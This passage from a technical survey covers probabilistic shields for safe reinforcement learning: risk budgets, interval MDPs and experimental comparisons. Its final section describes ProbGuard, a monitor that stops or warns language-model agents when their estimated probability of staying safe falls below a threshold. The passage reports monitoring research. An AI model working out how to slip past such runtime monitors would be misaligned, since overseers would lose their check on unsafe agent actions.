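$$V(h)=\max\Big\{V_{\min}(s),\ \max_{d\text{ allowed after }h}\ \sum_a d(a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(h\,d\,a\,s')\Big\}.$$

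The calculation ends because the log is finite. Beyond the last logged entry, the shield allows only the safest actions, so $V$ equals $V_{\min}$ there.

For the vehicle at $\nu=0.2$, suppose the first entry in the log is the first short cut. Adding it brings the highest risk to 0.19, so the method keeps it. The next entry, the second short cut after taking the first, would raise the highest risk to 0.271, so the method discards it. The last entry is the second short cut after skipping the first. The method keeps this entry because no single run can contain both allowed short cuts, so the highest risk stays at 0.19. The finished shield allows all three safe deterministic policies.

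In the coin example, the result depends on the order of the log. If heads comes first, the fatal action after heads uses up the whole allowance, so the method rejects the same action after tails, even if it would have earned the controller far more there. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries with another shield, so that less useful choices do not use up the allowance.

They prove that at every stage, some saturated shield agrees with the constructed one on all entries considered so far. The method can also allow any average of choices it already allows after the same history. This doesn't affect safety, because an average cannot be riskier than the riskiest choice in it.

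A memoryless version adds choices for a state regardless of how the run got there. It needs less data and storage because one entry covers every history that ends in that state. But as with the fixed sets of Junges and colleagues, its rule for the second short cut cannot depend on whether the vehicle took the first. Heck and colleagues outline a compromise in which the shield uses only the last few steps of the history, but they have not tested it.

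### Why the shield must not change during a run

An online shield collects its log while the controller is running. In the first run, it permits only the safest actions. After each run, it tries to add the choices that the controller proposed, and the enlarged shield applies in the next run. It therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time but may allow it later.

Updating the shield only between runs preserves the global bound, but updating it after every step can let an unsafe policy through. Heck and colleagues prove this with the coin example. Suppose the controller always takes the fatal action. If the coin comes up heads, the shield calculates that allowing the fatal action after heads would make the highest risk 0.5, so it allows the action. If the coin comes up tails, the shield calculates the same risk for allowing the fatal action after tails, and allows it too.

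Either enlarged shield would be safe for a whole run, but the choice between them is made only after the coin lands, so the first run is certain to fail. Keeping the additions for later runs would not help, because the bound of 0.5 must also hold for the first run.

### Risk and freedom in the experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models:

- a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with slippery floor and a pit
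- a power-management task in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out
- a drone delivery task on a grid of 13 by 8 cells, with obstacles and a zone where the drone can crash into others
- a larger delivery task on a grid of 21 by 15 cells, whose model has about 87,000 states

For each model they used a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that picks actions at random. With three thresholds for each, this gives 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold.

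The main comparison was with the additive δ-shield, which limits the excess risk of each action. All four models have a policy with no risk, so the multiplicative version allowed only risk-free actions and was of no use here.

The table shows some of the results, listing for each shield the remaining risk and then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allows. "Offline" is a shield with full memory, built from a log of a million steps.

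| Model and agent | $\nu$ | Risk without shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% | 0%, 2.0% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.2 | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 12.5%, 73.5% | 12.5%, 96.8% | 12.5%, 73.5% |
| Power, greedy | 0.01 | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.2% | 0.9%, 79.4% |
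| Power, random | 0.05 | 13.1% | 0%, 79.8% | 13.1%, 100% | 0.6%, 84.1% | 3.7%, 98.9% |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.2 | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% | 5.4%, 23.9% |
| Small drone, timid | 0.2 | 1.4% | 0%, 55.4% | 1.4%, 100% | 1.1%, 85.5% | 0.1%, 64.0% |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.2 | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% | 0%, 16.0% |

The local rule failed most clearly with the greedy agent in power management. With the threshold at $\nu=0.01$, the additive δ-shield never intervened and left the risk at 47.9%, while the constructed shields kept it at about 1%. Risk under the additive δ-shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. The shield often had either no effect or the same effect as the shield that allows only the safest actions, which supports the complaint that its parameter is hard to tune.

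The freedom gained from a constructed shield varies widely. In power management at $\nu=0.01$, it allowed only about two percentage points more of the greedy agent's choices than the shield with no excess risk. In the corridor at $\nu=0.2$, the share of the greedy agent's choices that were allowed rose from 2.0% to 96.8%.

The online shield was usually almost as permissive as the offline one. For the greedy agent in power management at $\nu=0.01$, it allowed 79.0% of choices. The largest gap was for the greedy agent on the small drone grid at $\nu=0.2$, where the online shield allowed 53.8% and the offline one 65.6%.

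The pessimistic shield allowed practically the same actions as the shield that permitted no excess risk. The optimistic shield often had no effect. In the corridor with the random agent, it allowed every action at $\nu=0.05$, although the agent fell into the pit in about 73% of the runs. A random agent spreads its runs over so many histories that no history accumulates much incurred risk.

The reported risks are not all comparable. A model checker computed them for most shields, but the figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated runs of 50 steps, which miss later failures. For example, the optimistic shield allowed all of the greedy agent's choices in power management, yet its reported risk is about 16.5%, compared with 47.9% for the same agent without a shield. The online shield's risk bound does not depend on these simulations because it follows from the proof.

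### Where the new shields allow less

In three cases at $\nu=0.2$, the additive δ-shield met the threshold and allowed noticeably more choices than any constructed shield. These were the timid and random agents on the small drone grid and the greedy agent on the large one. For the greedy agent, the δ-shield had a risk of 13.9% and allowed 91.5% of choices, while the offline shield had a risk of 20.0% and allowed 74.3%.

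However, the 13.9% figure applies to only one agent, and nobody could rely on it until a model checker had tested that agent with that shield. The offline shield keeps the risk at or below 20% for any agent, so it has to reserve part of that 20% for policies this agent does not follow.

The results also show the loss of permissiveness expected from the theorem. In eight of the 36 combinations, the agent already met the threshold without a shield, so a strongly permissive shield would have allowed all of its choices. In these eight cases, the offline shield allowed only between 84.1% and 99.7% of them, even though Heck and colleagues had built it from the same agent's behaviour. It might block more choices for an agent that behaves differently from the one in the log.

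Part of this loss probably comes from limited data. A shield with full memory can allow a risky choice only after a history that appears in the log, and a random agent rarely repeats a long history. In power management at $\nu=0.2$, the offline shield allowed 84.1% of the random agent's choices, while the memoryless shield allowed all of them. On the drone grids with the greedy agent, where the right decision depends more on the past, the memoryless shield was much more restrictive than the offline one.

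The experiments measure risk and the share of allowed choices for agents with fixed policies. They do not show how much reward an agent loses under a shield or how well it would learn under one.

### Time, memory and the model

The constructed shields are slower than local ones but still fast enough for many uses. On the small drone grid, the shield that allows only the safest actions answered about 2,700 queries per second, including simulation time. The offline shield answered 1,600 and the online shield 700. The shields with full memory must solve a small linear program for each query to check whether a choice is an average of allowed ones, and the online shield must also update itself. When runs were 200 steps long instead of 50, the online shield slowed to about 300 queries per second, or less than 4 milliseconds per query.

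The optimistic and pessimistic shields are almost as fast as a local one. Their formulas cover the whole history, but a program only has to keep a running total and the probability of the history so far.

Memory use depends more on how many different histories the shield stores than on the size of the model. The online shield needed 432 megabytes for the small drone grid and 99 for the large one. In power management, removing the history reduced memory use from 391 megabytes to 27. In most tests with the greedy agent at $\nu=0.2$, the offline shield came close to its final level of permissiveness after 40,000 steps, but the small drone grid took longer.

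All these guarantees assume that the MDP is fully known. A constructed shield uses the transition probabilities in every test it applies, so if the model's probability of a crash is too low, the shield can accept an addition that takes the true risk above $\nu$. Heck and colleagues expect that a model of only the safety-relevant parts of a system could be enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

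## Giving the controller a risk budget to spend

The shields of Heck and colleagues receive only the history of the current run, so they rely on an assumption about what the controller would have done if chance had turned out differently. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead lets the controller supply this information. A run starts with a risk budget of $\nu$. Before each step, the controller declares a budget for each state that could come next, and the amount declared for the state the run reaches becomes the new budget.

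### What the controller declares

The method adds the remaining budget $q$ to the state, so the controller acts on pairs $(s,q)$ and starts in $(s_0,\nu)$. In each pair it chooses a probability $v_a$ for every action $a$ and a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. These choices must satisfy

$$\sum_a v_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

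The next budget must therefore not exceed the current one on average. A sound version of value iteration computes the floor $\beta(s')$, an upper bound on the minimal risk $V_{\min}(s')$, before training starts. The floor is 1 in every bad state, so any probability of failing at the next step counts in full against the current budget.

The floor must also pass the test for certificates, which requires every state $s$ to have an action for which the average floor over the next states is at most $\beta(s)$. The controller then always has a permitted choice, since it can take that action and declare the floor for every next state.

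For the vehicle with two short cuts, let $\nu=0.2$ and let the floor be the exact minimal risk of 0.1 in all three states. If the vehicle takes the first short cut, the condition becomes

$$0.1\cdot 1+0.9\cdot\alpha(s_1)\le 0.2,$$

which leaves at most 0.111 for $s_1$. Taking the second short cut with probability $p$ has an average action risk of $0.1+0.09\,p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.123. If the vehicle is cautious in $s_0$, it keeps the whole 0.2 and can take the second short cut every time.

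| Choice in $s_0$ | Largest budget for $s_1$ | Highest probability of the second short cut |
|---|---|---|
| short cut | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| fair coin | 0.158 | 0.643 |
| cautious | 0.2 | 1 |

A vehicle that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take each short cut stays within these limits, although every fixed set of safe actions had to exclude this behavior.

### Why the total risk stays within the budget

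Let $r_n(s,q)$ be the probability that the controller reaches a bad state within $n$ steps, starting in $s$ with budget $q$. The proof uses induction on $n$ to show that $r_n(s,q)\le q$.

For $n=0$ the claim holds because the budget in a bad state is 1, and $r_0$ is 0 everywhere else. For the next step, $r_{n+1}(s,q)$ is the average of $r_n$ over the next states. If the claim holds for $n$ steps, this is at most the average of their budgets, which is at most $q$ by the first condition. Letting $n$ grow shows that a run starting in $(s_0,\nu)$ fails with probability at most $\nu$. The budget has the same role as the certificate $C$ in the earlier supermartingale argument, but the controller chooses the budget's values during the run.

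The floor prevents the controller from declaring budgets that are too small to meet. Without it, the vehicle could take both short cuts and declare 0.111 for $s_1$ and 0.012 for $s_2$. The averages would all be within the limits, but the crossing in $s_2$ fails with probability 0.1 whatever the vehicle does. A floor of 0.1 rules out the 0.012 budget.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states the theorem for policies that are memoryless in the shielded model, so the budget is their only record of the past. The induction uses only the two conditions at each step, so the bound also holds if a learner updates its network during a run. Individual training runs can still fail, but at $\nu=0.01$, at most ten in a thousand do on average.

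### What happens to the best safe policy

A safe policy can satisfy the conditions by declaring its own probability of failure from each next state. These probabilities average exactly to its risk in the current state, and none is below the minimal risk for that next state. If the floor equals this minimal risk, the best policy in the shielded model therefore earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP.

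That best policy may need memory in the original MDP because the learner discounts rewards but not risk. In the shielded model, it needs no memory beyond the remaining budget.

The result preserves the best reward but not every individual policy. Budgets belong to next states, so if the vehicle picks its action in $s_0$ by coin toss, it has the same budget in $s_1$ whichever action it picks. It therefore cannot follow the rule "take the second short cut only if I took the first", which has a risk of 0.1855. It can instead take the second short cut in 47.4% of all runs that reach $s_1$, with the same risk and the same expected number of short cuts.

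With an approximate floor, the controller loses some freedom. If $\beta$ is 0.12 instead of 0.1 in all three states, the first short cut needs a budget of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.12 = 0.208, and the vehicle can take it in at most 91% of runs. The paper proves that such losses vanish as the floor approaches the true minimal risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $\nu$. At $\nu=0.1$ no policy does, so any overestimate in $s_0$ would put the floor above the starting budget, and the method could not begin.

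### Commitments about branches that do not occur

The impossibility theorem does not apply here, because the controller declares a budget for every branch before the random outcome is known, and the shields in the theorem never receive these budgets. This is an interpretation of the two definitions and appears in neither paper. Heck and colleagues mention the method only as a way to train policies that account for their own safety budget.

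In the coin example at $\nu=0.5$, a controller that always takes the fatal action would need a budget of 1 after both heads and tails. These budgets average 1, which violates the first condition before the coin lands.

A finished controller that declares no budgets cannot use this shield directly. Someone would first have to compute its probability of failure from each state, and that calculation would already show whether the controller is safe. The method therefore suits controllers that train inside the shielded model, whereas the shields of Heck and colleagues also work with existing controllers.

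The learner's future risk is unknown during training, so the amounts it declares are partly guesses. If it sets aside too little risk for a state, the shield restricts its actions there, and if it sets aside too much, the surplus goes unused. Neither error can raise the total risk above $\nu$, and the learner corrects both as it optimizes for reward.

### Recording only what a run has already cost

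Earlier methods also added a safety number to the state. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds a number that tracks how much of a cost allowance the run has used. With this number in the state and a reshaped reward, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. The aim is to satisfy the safety constraint with probability 1.

Such a record is of little help with a bound on the probability of failure. If failure has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, every run that has not failed has a recorded cost of 0. In $s_1$, a vehicle that survived the first short cut would have the same record as one that avoided it, although the first has a remaining budget of 0.111 and the second has 0.2. Limiting the cost of each run to 0.2 would also forbid failure entirely, a requirement the vehicle cannot meet because of the crossing.

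*RECREG* fixes a risk allowance for each step in advance. In a run of $T$ steps, each step can get $\nu/T$, and a run without a time limit can use a series of shrinking allowances. A backup policy, trained to be as safe as possible, takes over whenever the risk of the proposed action equals or exceeds the allowance for that step. For the vehicle, three steps at $\nu=0.2$ give an allowance of 0.067 each. Even the cautious action has a risk of 0.1, so the backup policy drives throughout and takes no short cut. Unlike a budget, this scheme does not carry unused allowance forward to later steps.

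### Training with a known model

A neural network has to output both the budgets and the probabilities of the actions. The implementation in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets it output two actions, a preferred one and an alternative. If the declared budgets permit the preferred action, the system executes it. If they permit only the alternative, the system mixes the two and gives the preferred action the largest probability the budget allows. In $s_1$ with a budget of 0.111, if the short cut is the preferred action, the system would take it 12.3% of the time. If the budgets permit neither action, the system uses a weighted average of permitted mixtures.

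The paper tested the method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on six tasks:

| Task | States in the safety model | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a data buffer without using the fast mode too often | 462 | 0.001 |
| Reaching a coloured zone among bombs | 81 | 0.05 |
| The same on a larger grid with changing goals | 900 | 0.05 |
| Crossing a bridge over lava, two layouts | 400 each | 0.01 |
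| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 |

The safety model for Pac-Man leaves out the coins, just as Jansen and colleagues' model left out the dots. The comparison included PPO without a shield and two methods that train the policy to stay within a cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for violations and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. CPO restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost near the limit.

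The shielded agent stayed within the permitted risk throughout training in all six tasks. In the bomb and bridge tasks, it reached or came close to the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO, and much more slowly in the bridge task, where the direct route is too dangerous and the agent had to discover the detour. It never needed more than 100,000 steps. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraint but did not optimise the reward.

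Very small risk limits might have put CPO and PPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage, so the paper repeated the comparison with a permitted risk of 0.5 and three training runs per method instead of ten. CPO then found the best policy in the smaller bomb task and the buffer task, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either task. On the larger bomb grid and both bridges, neither method converged within a million steps.

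The shielded agent used the transition probabilities to compute its floor, but the rival methods had no access to them, so the comparison mainly shows how much knowing the model helps. The paper argues that linear programming, the established way to obtain strict guarantees, scales worse, but it does not run that method on any of the tasks. It also does not test a local shield with the same model, which would have shown how much reward the agent gains or loses by using a risk budget.

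### Replacing the model with a learned cost estimate

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the budget to settings where the transition probabilities are unknown. Its method, ProSh, limits the expected discounted cost of a run instead of the probability of failure. It replaces the floor with a critic, a network that learns to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action.

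Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be this estimate and $\hat V(s)$ the lowest estimate in state $s$. Without the discount factor, one step works as follows:

1. The controller has a remaining budget $x$. It gives every action a probability and a budget $y_a$. The shield raises any $y_a$ that is below $\hat Q(s,a)$ to that value.
2. If the average of these budgets is at most $x$, the controller's choice stands. Otherwise the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the average down to $x$. If $x$ is below even $\hat V(s)$, the shield uses only that action.
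3. After action $a$ leads to $s'$, the new budget is $y_a-\hat Q(s,a)+\hat V(s')$.

The controller thus assigns budgets to actions instead of next states. Every possible next state receives the full amount that the controller adds above the estimated minimum. This method doesn't require transition probabilities, but it makes the budget less flexible. In the coin example with a limit of 0.5, the controller would have a budget of 0.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails. It could take the fatal action half the time after either result, but it couldn't take it every time after heads in exchange for never taking it after tails. If only the fatal action after heads earned a reward, the controller would earn half as much as the best safe policy.

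Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore prove only for deterministic environments that ProSh preserves the best policy, up to the critic's error. They suggest that another learned function could divide the budget among the possible next states when outcomes are random.

### A guarantee in expectation

Let $\Delta$ be the largest error of the critic over all states and actions, $\gamma_c<1$ the discount factor for costs, and $x_0$ the starting budget, which must cover the estimated minimal cost. The main theorem states that

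$$\text{expected discounted cost}\;\le\;x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

The appendix proves a slightly weaker version, with $x_0/\gamma_c$ in place of $x_0$. The experiments use $\gamma_c=0.995$, so the difference is only 0.5%.

The error term matters far more. At the same discount factor it is $400\,\Delta$, so an error of 0.01 can add 4 to the expected cost, compared with limits of 10 and 5 in the experiments. Measuring $\Delta$ requires knowing the true minimal costs. It tends to zero in some settings, such as when the critic is a table and the agent explores every state and action often enough. Early in training it may be large, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose starting with a budget somewhat below the limit. The bound also tends to infinity as $\gamma_c$ approaches 1, so it gives no useful guarantee for the undiscounted probability of failure.

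Exploration adds another term. If random noise replaces the shielded action with probability $\xi$ at each step, and no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the expected cost can rise by up to

$$\frac{\xi\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_c)\,(1-(1-\xi)\gamma_c)}.$$

For $\xi=0.01$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma_c=0.995$, this is about 134, while the highest possible discounted cost is 200. The experiments also used a different kind of noise, adding a small random amount to actions instead of occasionally replacing them. The theory therefore guarantees little about safety during training at these settings, and the evidence for that safety is mostly experimental.

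### ProSh on simulated robots

The tests used six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Two robots had to run or hop fast without exceeding a speed limit. A point-shaped robot and a small car each had to circle inside a boundary and, in a separate task, reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Each step that broke the rule counted as one violation. The comparison covered CPO, two Lagrangian methods, FOCOPS, and PPO with the state augmentation of Sootla and colleagues.

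| Task | Cost limit | Cost under ProSh | Reward compared with PPO-Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 10 | below the limit throughout | higher |
| Hopper | 10 | below the limit throughout | lower |
| Point robot, circle | 10 | below the limit after a few steps | higher |
| Car, circle | 10 | below the limit after a few steps | higher |
| Point robot, goal | 5 | below the limit on average, with violations | higher |
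| Car, goal | 5 | below the limit on average, above it within one standard deviation | higher |

Only PPO-Sauté stayed safe in all six tasks, but it earned almost no reward in the two goal tasks. The Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit in most tasks, and CPO and FOCOPS kept fluctuating around it. In the goal tasks, CPO and FOCOPS earned more reward than ProSh but violated the limit more.

The low rewards of PPO-Sauté are consistent with its stricter aim of keeping every run within the cost limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example where the limit is 0.5. The best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5. One of the actions leads to a run that costs more than 0.5, so a method that limits the cost of each run has to exclude this policy. ProSh allows it because ProSh limits only the expected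 cost.

Each result comes from three training runs, which are too few to show how often a run of ProSh would break the limit. ProSh also used different learning rates for different tasks, while the other methods used the settings supplied with their software library, so some of ProSh's advantage in reward may come from tuning.

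## When the model itself is estimated from data

A model checker's guarantee holds for the model, and it holds for the real system only as far as the model's transition probabilities are right. Engineers often have to estimate these probabilities from recorded runs, as Zhou and Li did for the pole and the car. The estimates are never exact, and small errors accumulate over a run as small risks do.

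### How estimation errors accumulate

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Let the model and the real system run side by side under the same policy. One can link their random outcomes so that, as long as both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They then stay together for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and while they are together, either both have failed or neither has. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most

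$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\;\le\;n\,\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 200 steps, the limit is 18.1 percentage points, so a controller with a computed risk of 5% could have a true risk of 23%. The same formula applies to a shield that permits a fresh risk at every step. Some systems reach the limit. For example, if a machine fails with probability 0.001 per step but the model sets that probability to 0, the computed risk is 0 and the true risk is 18.1%. Most errors have a smaller effect, because some offset each other and others concern states that the policy rarely visits.

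Without a step bound, no positive $\varepsilon$ is small enough for all models. In the earlier example, a run fails with probability $10^{-7}$ per step and ends safely with the same probability, so the true risk is 0.5. A model that left out the failure would be wrong by only $10^{-7}$ per step but would give a risk of 0.

High precision also takes a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million observations of the same action in the same state. The alternative is to accept less precise estimates and account for the uncertainty in the calculation.

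### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each possible transition. Every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within these ranges and add up to 1 is a member of it. Robust model checking computes the risk for the worst member. If $I(s,a)$ is the set of permitted distributions over next states, the minimal risk solves

$$x_s=\min_a\ \max_{P\in I(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,x_{s'},$$

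with $x_s=1$ in bad states. The inner maximum is easy to find: give every next state its lower limit, then assign the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first, up to their upper limits. PRISM and Storm both support such calculations. If the true MDP is a member, the result can't be lower than the true minimal risk. The same holds for the risk of a single policy, whose own choices replace the minimum over actions.

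Suppose that engineers have estimated each of the vehicle's dangers, the two short cuts and the crossing, at 0.1 with a margin of 0.02. A policy that takes one short cut has an estimated risk of 0.19, but in the worst member the risk is

$$0.12+0.88\cdot 0.12\approx 0.226,$$

so the policy fails a robust check at $\nu=0.2$. With a margin of 0.005, the worst case is 0.199 and the policy passes. Robust checking can reject safe policies because it assumes that all the errors point in the dangerous direction at once.

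### From single estimates to the whole model

The guarantee requires every range to contain its true probability at the same time. The vehicle has three actions with uncertain outcomes and two outcomes for each, which makes six ranges. If each holds with 90% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 40% confidence that all six do. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with the permitted error for the whole model and divide it equally among the transitions. If $m$ is the number of transitions, $\delta$ the permitted error for the model, and $N$ the number of times the data contain the action in that state, each estimate gets the margin

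$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For the vehicle, $m=6$ and $\delta=0.1$, so a margin of 0.005 requires 95,750 observations of each uncertain action, compared with 59,915 when estimating a single probability. The number grows slowly with the size of the model because $m$ appears inside a logarithm. A model with 118,000 states, four actions in each and four outcomes per action has about 1.9 million transitions, and the same margin requires about 349,000 observations per action. The main difficulty is collecting that many observations for every action in every state that matters, including states that the system seldom enters.

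A result such as "with 90% confidence, the risk is at most 1%" combines two probabilities. It allows a 10% chance that the data were misleading, in which case the result does not limit the risk. Averaged over all the datasets the engineers might have collected, the probability of failure could be as high as 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 10.9%. A strict risk threshold is therefore of limited use unless the confidence is correspondingly high.

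### A shield computed from a fixed dataset

Galesloot and colleagues use interval MDPs for offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only recorded runs of an existing controller and can't try out actions itself. The user must specify which states are bad, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, so the method estimates only the transition probabilities.

The shield allows an action if, even in the worst member of the interval MDP, the safest continuation has a high enough probability of reaching a target without first entering a bad state. The limit on the probability of failure was 0.2 in three of the four test environments and 0.01 in the fourth. The confidence level was 90% in all four.

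The learning algorithm, SPIBB, starts from the existing controller, keeps its probabilities for actions that are rare in the data, and otherwise moves towards the action with the highest estimated value. SPIBB alone assumes that the existing controller is safe. The shielded version drops this assumption by removing the blocked actions from the existing controller and dividing their probability equally among the allowed ones.

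The environments were randomly generated MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, a slippery frozen lake, and a small Pac-Man maze with two randomly moving ghosts and about 118,000 states. Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and compared the learners' average reward over all runs and over the ten worst. Shielded learners generally did better on both measures with small datasets, and about as well as unshielded ones with large datasets. In Pac-Man, the ten worst shielded runs had a higher average reward than the unshielded runs as a whole, at every dataset size.

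These figures measure safety only indirectly. Bad states were the only source of negative rewards, so a negative total shows that a policy sometimes fails. A policy with a positive total can also fail, because successes can outweigh failures, and the comparison doesn't include failure rates. More data also made the shield less strict, because narrower ranges lower the worst-case risks and more actions then fall within a fixed limit. In some environments, the shielded version of the old controller earned less as the dataset grew.

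The guarantee is local. With 90% confidence, each allowed action leaves some continuation whose risk is within the limit, provided every state has such an action. If a state has none, the implementation allows the actions whose risk is closest to the limit. Galesloot and colleagues state that they ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable. With a limit of 0.2, their rule would let the vehicle take both short cuts, for a total risk of 0.271, even if data were unlimited.

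### A shield that learns while the agent explores

Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shield starts with no data but requires the set of possible transitions. It counts how often each transition occurs while the agent is learning. Every 1,000 episodes, the program estimates a new model from these counts and computes a new shield. By default, the shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%.

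At the start, the ranges can be so wide that a robust shield treats every action as dangerous. It doesn't distinguish known risky actions from untried ones, so it may block the exploration that would narrow the ranges. Brorholt and colleagues tested an optimistic shield, which assumes the best member of the interval MDP. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the optimistic shield allows the action and the robust shield blocks it. They also let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

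The tests covered five environments, with 100 repetitions for each setting. PRISM computed the risk of each final policy in the true model. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two long roads, one safe and one that gives a higher reward but may end in an accident. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. In "aircraft", it must keep its distance from another plane. The table shows the average risk of the final policies for different lookaheads.

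| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads | Gravity | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 8.2% |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 8.3% |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.3% |

The first two columns show the effect of a horizon that moves with the controller. At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead let the agent take the dangerous road every time. In the gravity environment, where an unshielded agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes, the shield helped a great deal even with a short lookahead. Lengthening the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

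In the aircraft environment, episodes last only 20 steps, so a lookahead of 25 covers the whole run. The risk still exceeded the 5% limit. The shield seldom found an action within the limit and mostly fell back on the actions it estimated to be safest. Its caution was also counterproductive, because the agent had often flown the first passable route, so the ranges there were narrow and the route looked safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried. The optimistic shields led to safer policies here.

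The guarantee is again local, and Brorholt and colleagues note that a memoryless shield can lead to states where even the local limit fails. The confidence depends on how the program computes the ranges. One option uses Hoeffding's inequality, and its ranges contain the true model with 90% confidence. That figure applies to each estimated model separately, not jointly to all the models in a training run. The default option, which produced all the results in the table, adjusts its ranges faster but has no stated confidence. The random steps that ignore the shield have no bound.

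### A whole-run bound from a learned model

A risk budget can provide a global guarantee for an interval MDP. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep the rule that the controller declares a budget for every possible next state, but they require the average of these budgets to stay within the current budget even under the worst probabilities in the ranges. Every policy that follows this rule has a whole-run risk of at most $\nu$ in every MDP whose probabilities lie within the ranges. The same bound holds in the real system with the confidence that the ranges contain its true probabilities. ProSh, which replaces the model with a learned cost estimate, has no comparable bound on the probability of failure.

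Uncertainty in the estimated probabilities reduces how often the vehicle may take the second short cut. With exact probabilities and $\nu=0.2$, a vehicle that has taken the first short cut may still take the second with probability 0.123. With a margin of 0.005 on each danger, the crossing alone needs a budget of 0.105. The first short cut leaves at most 0.106, so the vehicle may take the second with a probability of only 0.012.

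Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that rewards in their experiments recovered as the number of samples grew. Shields based on point estimates, which treat the estimated probabilities as exact, could break the safety requirement.

### Markov models of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calls to software tools or commands to a robot. Nobody can write down its full state space, since its behaviour may depend on every word it has read. Researchers have therefore fitted small Markov models to records of these agents' actions and checked the models while the agents run.

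*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Pro2Guard*) describes each moment of an agent's run by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than permitted. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs, adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, and turns the counts into the probabilities of a Markov chain. During a new run, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

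This calculation assumes that the agent will continue to act as it usually does, rather than in the safest possible way, so it avoids one cause of the gap between local and global safety. However, the monitor still applies its threshold separately in each state, and an agent that has received a warning may behave differently from how it behaved in the records.

Wang and colleagues fitted each chain to 30 recorded runs of an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini as it did household tasks in a simulator, and measured the following rates.

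| Response to a low probability of staying safe | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Part of the improvement comes from completing fewer tasks. Cancelling tasks at random before they start, until only 10.42% end in success, would cut the unsafe rate to about 7.1%, so stopping at a threshold of 0.9 gains less than the drop from 40.63% suggests. The warnings left 14.07% of runs unsafe, much better than the 32.7% that random cancellation would have left at the same rate of completed tasks.

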